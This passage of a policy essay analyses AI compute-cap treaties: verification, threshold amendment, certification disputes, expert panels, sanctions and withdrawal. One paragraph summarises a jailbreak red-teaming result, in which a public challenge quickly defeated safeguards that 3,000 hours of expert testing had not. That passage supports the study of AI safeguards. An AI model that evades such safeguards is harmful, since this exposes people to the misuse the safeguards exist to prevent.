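Combining detection methods could make a breach harder to hide. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: security features in chips, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6 percent of the time. But some layers can fail together, because a government that can intimidate whistleblowers can also coach the people inspectors interview. Baker and colleagues warn that it will probably be possible to circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done.

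Verification can deter cheating without catching every breach. In a model that Parshall borrows from arms control, a cheat who is caught loses the gain and also incurs a penalty. A 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the gain equals the penalty, but 90 percent is needed if the gain is nine times the penalty. A government that expects a secret model to give it lasting military dominance might accept almost any risk. Daley, writing about monitoring in general, says that a country expecting a decisive lead has little reason to agree to it.

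Better training methods strengthen the pessimistic case because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If efficiency triples each year, a job that takes 10,000 chips now will take about 370 in three years. The job could then move from a site that satellites can usually find to one that looks like an ordinary building. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first and the controls on new and declared chips to hold up better.

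A low cap is harder to verify exactly, but it leaves more room for error. Suppose dangerous models need 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24. A state with 16 hidden chips could pass the cap in about two years, but it would have done only about 1% of the computation a dangerous model needs. It would need about 1,600 chips to build a dangerous model in that time, and inspectors would have a much better chance of finding those. Treaty members could therefore tolerate some undetected breaches near the cap, although a cap this low would also ban many harmless models.

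That margin probably makes a cap workable against companies and small states, whose own governments or more powerful neighbours want to find the chips. It is much less convincing against the United States or China. Either could probably hide 10,000 chips if determined to, and with that many it could train the dangerous model in this example in under four months. Until better detection methods exist, each would rely mainly on its own spies and the other's whistleblowers.

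## Moving the line, settling disputes and leaving

A compute cap has to fall as training methods improve, but states often take years to amend a treaty. Domestic lawmakers face the same problem on a smaller scale. The EU let the Commission change its threshold, while California's legislature kept that power for itself, and neither threshold has changed.

### A power that Europe has not used

Article 51 of the *AI Act* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example after algorithmic improvements. The Commission must first consult experts from every member state, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*. The amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months or revoke the Commission's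 power to amend the threshold. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law that rewrote dozens of the Act's other provisions, kept this procedure and left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that the European Commission still had not committed to one in April 2026. When the Commission announced that enforcement would start in August, it did not mention a new threshold.

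By August 2026, the 10^25 FLOP threshold was 32 months old. If training methods become three times more efficient each year, a run of that size in August 2026 could match one of about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP from December 2023.

The wording of Article 51 supports raising the threshold because the leading runs have grown, but it also supports lowering it because training methods have improved. A treaty should avoid this ambiguity by stating what its cap is meant to hold constant. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the agency could test the models from permitted runs and use the results as evidence when deciding whether the limits need to change.

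In California, only the legislature can change the definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust them, but legislators removed that power to address opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Department of Technology's role is to give yearly advice. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, that advice must follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. Even if legislators acted on the first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, the change would ordinarily take effect a year later.

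### How treaties change their numbers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fast procedure and a slow one for changing its controls. Members can *adjust* the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already controls. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, Article 2 lets two-thirds of those voting decide, provided that this includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

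Members used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustments took effect after about eight months and the amendment after about 25. In an AI treaty, lowering a cap from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be like an adjustment. Replacing compute with some other measure would be more like adding a chemical, which requires an amendment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in an annex. Under Article XV, if the convention's Executive Council recommends a change to the annex, the change passes unless a member objects within 90 days. An objection sends the matter to the full conference, which can approve the change by two-thirds of those voting if it can't reach consensus. The change normally takes effect 180 days after members are notified that it was approved. Members used this procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents after the 2018 attack in Salisbury,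 England. The process took about 20 months from the first proposal. The convention's main text is much harder to change, because an amendment fails if any member votes against it, and if it passes, every country that voted for it must ratify it.

The last column below shows how much a fixed cap would loosen during each procedure if efficiency tripled every year. A figure of 2 means that, by the end of the procedure, developers who obey the cap could match a run that would have been twice the cap at the start.

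| Procedure | Who can stop the change | Time | Loosening of a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Parliament or Council | 3 to 6 months after notification | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| Montreal adjustment | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | 8 months (1990–91) | 2.1 times |
| California | Legislature or governor | 12 months from the first recommendations | 3 times |
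| Chemical weapons annex | More than a third of those voting | 20 months (2018–20) | 6 times |
| Montreal amendment | More than a third of those voting; a country can also stay out by not ratifying | 25 months (1990–92) | 10 times |

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^25 FLOP. After a year, methods have become three times more efficient, and members agree to lower the cap to 3.3 × 10^24. Their amendment takes two years to come into force. By then, methods are 27 times more efficient than at the start, so holding ability constant would require a cap of 3.7 × 10^23. The new cap is therefore nine times too high when it takes effect. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, a cap set the same way would be 36 times too high.

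Treaty drafters could avoid much of this delay by writing the decline into the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol does with its phase-out schedules. The cap might fall to a third of its value each year unless members voted to stop it, so it would keep falling even if they deadlocked. The schedule would still rest on a guess about how fast efficiency will improve. If efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, the cap would be 2.25 times too strict after two years, and if it grew sixfold each year, the cap would be four times too loose. Members could correct errors of that size with an adjustment, and they would probably need to, because a cap that slowed research into better methods would make the schedule too strict.

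The draft in If Anyone Builds It has a faster procedure for emergencies. The head of its agency could change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. To last beyond 30 days, the change would need a majority of the council members present and voting. The same majority could approve an increase that the agency proposed. Because the council has 15 members and can meet with ten present, six votes could be enough to raise the global cap. An exception for a single medical model needs ten. A lawyer could argue that a large increase is a fundamental revision and needs every member's consent, but the draft doesn't say how large an increase would have to be to count as one.

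It would be safer to make the cap easier to lower than to raise. The agency's head could lower it temporarily, and a two-thirds vote could raise it. The leading countries would object that a majority of weaker ones could use easy reductions to hold them back. The draft's rule that each emergency reduction lapses after 30 days unless confirmed would partly answer that objection.

Domestic courts might not enforce a change that diplomats make abroad. In 2006 a US appeals court held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members about the pesticide methyl bromide was not law that American courts could enforce. Congress would have to state in a statute that the American cap follows the treaty's number. It might refuse, since such a statute would let a foreign vote change a domestic ban.

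### Claims for a lower or a higher tier

Developers under a tiered cap would bring two kinds of claim. Some, like Babelwerk in the European example, would argue that their model is too weak for its tier. Others would concede that their model is powerful but argue that it is safe enough for a certificate in a higher tier. These developers would have to show that the model's safeguards withstand attack and that the model does not pursue dangerous goals of its own.

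Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives an example of how misleading such evidence can be. In work by Zou and colleagues, testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to get harmful output from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When a similar challenge was open to the public, several people found methods that worked on all ten within five days. A certifier that relied on the first result would have approved the safeguards, so a treaty should require an open challenge before certification, at least for misuse that people can test without endangering anyone.

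While a claim is pending, a developer that has not started training should wait. A model that inspectors move into a forbidden tier after its release is a harder case. If it runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can still switch it off after losing the claim, so the treaty could let existing customers keep using it while forbidding further training and publication of the weights. If inspectors have evidence of immediate danger, the developer should suspend the model before contesting the decision.

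Under the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, a government that receives another's complaint about a suspected breach has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If that doesn't settle the matter, the council can investigate. This is fast for diplomacy, but a large hidden cluster could finish a forbidden run before the explanation arrived. Most treaties let only governments bring disputes. Under such a rule, a developer that wanted to contest its tier would need its government to take up the case, and the government might favor a rival company or drop the claim in exchange for something else. Letting developers contest their tiers directly, with the right to written reasons, would reduce that risk.

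### A panel of experts

The EU's scientific panel only advises the Commission, but a treaty could give a similar panel the final decision. Uuk reports that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body that would monitor AI safety. The United States has resisted international regulation, and without its cooperation a panel would struggle to examine the leading American models.

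Besides experts with ties to developers, a panel might include experts whom governments nominated for their loyalty. Suppose 12 of 60 panel members secretly follow one government's instructions, and the treaty body draws five members by lot for each case. If a majority decides, that government controls the outcome about 5 percent of the time. If a certificate needs all five votes, the government can block it whenever at least one of its experts is drawn, which happens about 69 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity therefore makes it hard for a government to get an unsafe model certified but easy for it to block a safe one.

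A country can also stop a panel from working by refusing to appoint its members. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body hears appeals in trade disputes between governments. The United States blocked new appointments to it, and since December 2019 it has had too few members to hear a case. A country that loses before a lower panel can still appeal, and the unheard appeal usually keeps the decision from becoming binding. An AI treaty could let panel members stay until their successors take office.

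Finke raises the different objection that honest experts and governments may disagree about what matters. A government might worry more about unemployment than the experts do, or accept more risk for the same benefit. Governments that expected to be overruled on such questions would be less willing to join. Governments should therefore set the published conditions, and a panel should decide only whether a model meets them.

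### A vote of the parties

Governments could instead decide each application by vote. They would then be responsible for the result, but most would have to judge a model they couldn't examine. Requiring consensus would let a rival veto any certificate. A majority vote would encourage the applicant's government to buy support with aid, chips or access to the model.

The Montreal Protocol's double majority would not solve this. Suppose a certificate needed a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of the others. If only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

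Exceptions also tend to favour countries that can argue for them year after year. Developed countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, except for critical uses. Governments proposed the exceptions, a technical committee reviewed them and the members decided. American strawberry growers kept an exception for about another decade. That delay was tolerable for a pesticide whose total use was falling, but one exception for a dangerous AI model could cause a catastrophe.

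### Recognising each other's certificates

Under mutual recognition, each country would certify its own developers and every other member would accept the result, much as in the proposals by Trager and Belfield. Certification could not stall in a deadlocked vote, and secrets would stay in their home country. But a government could approve its favourite company too easily, and developers might move to the country with the most lenient certifier.

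Aviation had this problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. Countries relied heavily on American approval of the plane, and the US regulator had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. After two crashes that killed 346 people, China and many other countries grounded the plane in March 2019, before the United States did. Withdrawing recognition worked because each country could keep the plane out of its own airspace. It would protect countries much less from a model whose dangers cross borders, such as one that can attack their computers from a data centre abroad.

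The EU has tools for supervising weak certifiers. The July amendments let the Commission delegate the testing of some high-risk AI systems to accredited bodies and withdraw the delegation immediately if a body does the work badly. The amendments also give the AI Office four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request to investigate a provider. Treaty members could adopt a similar deadline for reviewing one another's certificates, but the power to withdraw a delegation would be harder to copy because no authority stands above the American and Chinese regulators. Either country could suspend recognition, but the other would probably see this as a move in a trade war.

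A combination looks safer than any one of these designs. National regulators could examine the model first, and a panel drawn by lot could then review their work and decide by majority vote before a fixed deadline. Governments could overturn the panel's approval by a simple majority but would need two-thirds to overturn a refusal. This would still give a group of hostile governments too much power to refuse, which is a drawback of making unsafe approvals difficult.

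### What the first certified developer gains

If a certificate covers a single model, its developer has the tier to itself until the next applicant succeeds. If that is worth an extra $500 million a month, a year alone in the tier is worth $6 billion, and each further month of delay for the second applicant adds $500 million. The first developer could spend heavily on lawyers, lobbyists and studies meant to cast doubt on its rival's tests. The first developer's government might help, especially if the model had military value.

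The advantage could also grow, because the developer could use its stronger model for research into the next one, and its tests might become the standard that later applicants have to meet. A rival government might leave the treaty at this point instead of waiting for its own developer to get a certificate.

Finke instead assumes that members raise the limit for everyone once they agree that the conditions are met. No developer gets a head start, but a careless one enters the higher tier together with a careful one. A compromise would be to decide applications in rounds. Every developer that applied within the same six months would get an answer on the same day, and each would still have to pass. The first applicant would lose up to six months, and the public would wait longer for its model. The delay seems justified because it would remove part of the incentive to race for the first certificate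 and then obstruct the second.

### Fining a company and punishing a state

Domestic regulators can ultimately call the police. For most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, the July amendments let the AI Office enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal offices. If the company resists, national authorities must help the Office, with the police if necessary. The Office can also charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply, or about €5.5 million for a company with yearly turnover of €40 billion. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also keep a model off the market.

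Treaty bodies have much weaker penalties. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights after inspectors found that its air force had used chemical weapons. The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto sanctions against their own country.

Trade restrictions have a better record. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in controlled chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and every member state of the United Nations eventually joined. Money for developing countries and available substitutes also helped. Under If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, the default would similarly be not to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. This would put less pressure on the two countries that lead in AI, as would the chip ban that Belfield proposes.

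The same draft allows force as a last resort. Members could sabotage AI development in another country, seize its chips or destroy its data centres, even if that country had never joined. They would have to publish their reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would agree not to retaliate. But a treaty can't normally take away the rights of countries that haven't accepted it, and governments disagree about whether self-defence covers an attack that hasn't begun. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. The threat of force is most credible against small states, which are also the easiest to pressure in other ways.

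### How a state could leave

A company usually can't escape a law while it still does business where the law applies, but a state can leave many treaties just by giving notice. Finke examined eight past agreements on arms and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending once its purpose is achieved. Their exit clauses mostly cover members that want to leave early.

| Agreement | What happened |
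|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members don't recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody has left, but Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation |
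| Paris Agreement on climate | The United States left, rejoined and left again |
| New START, on nuclear weapons | Russia suspended participation before the treaty expired in 2026 |

Finke proposes a compute limit that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

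The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could respond before the data centre was finished. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, countries generally can't withdraw from a treaty that lacks such a clause unless its members intended to allow withdrawal or its nature implies that right. They could still try to rely on a fundamental change of circumstances, but the convention makes that difficult.

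The *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it goes. This would protect the remaining members if the country complied. But a government that leaves because it believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to give up its chips first, so the clause might encourage it to stay in the treaty and cheat.

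The end of Finke's five-year term may be more dangerous than early withdrawal. A member that wanted to race would only have to reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. A fixed limit would also be much looser by then. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in the fifth year could match one of 2.4 × 10^26 at the start. It would be safer to keep the limit in force until members agreed to replace it. Similarly, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let its members choose after 25 years whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

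### Whether the freedom to leave makes a cap worthless

A pessimist would say that a treaty would restrain everyone except the two countries that matter most, because the United States and China could leave at any time and nobody could punish them. Finke largely agrees about punishment. Unless members could shut down each other's chips, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and even that incentive could weaken if advanced AI made a country less dependent on trade.

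The best reply is that leaving openly also frees the other side from the caps. Suppose a year's lead in AI is worth 100 points to a country, and an unrestricted race does it 60 points of harm. If it could start a year before its rival, it would gain 40 points overall. If its notice let the rival prepare and cut the lead to two months, the lead would be worth about 17 points and leaving would make the country 43 points worse off. This result depends on both governments fearing the race and on the rival being able to catch up. A country with much better chips or training methods might keep a longer lead even after giving notice.

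Requiring notice of withdrawal does nothing about a member that stays and cheats. The biological weapons treaty had no withdrawals but at least one serious violation, so drafters should worry more about hidden training than about formal exits.

Leaving would take longer if each member wrote the cap into its own statutes, because companies would remain bound after their government left the treaty until legislators repealed the law. A determined government with a loyal legislature could repeal it quickly, and a secret military programme might be exempt anyway. In other countries, courts, opposition parties and the developers' critics would have time to object.

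A treaty can also be useful without lasting forever. The Washington Naval Treaty restrained the construction of large warships for about 14 years. A few years' delay in AI development could be valuable if researchers used it to develop better safety methods, but much less so if developers spent it stockpiling chips for the day the cap ended. Finke warns that they might do this if they expected members not to renew the cap.

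Hardware locks could eventually prevent a country that leaves from using its AI chips, unless it could bypass them. Finke cites proposals in which members collectively hold digital keys to one another's chips, and each can stop the others' development by withholding its key. Governments would have to trust that nobody would use the keys for blackmail, and would need time to install locks strong enough to resist a state. Until then, a treaty between the United States and China would depend on each believing that it would be worse off if both resumed the race.
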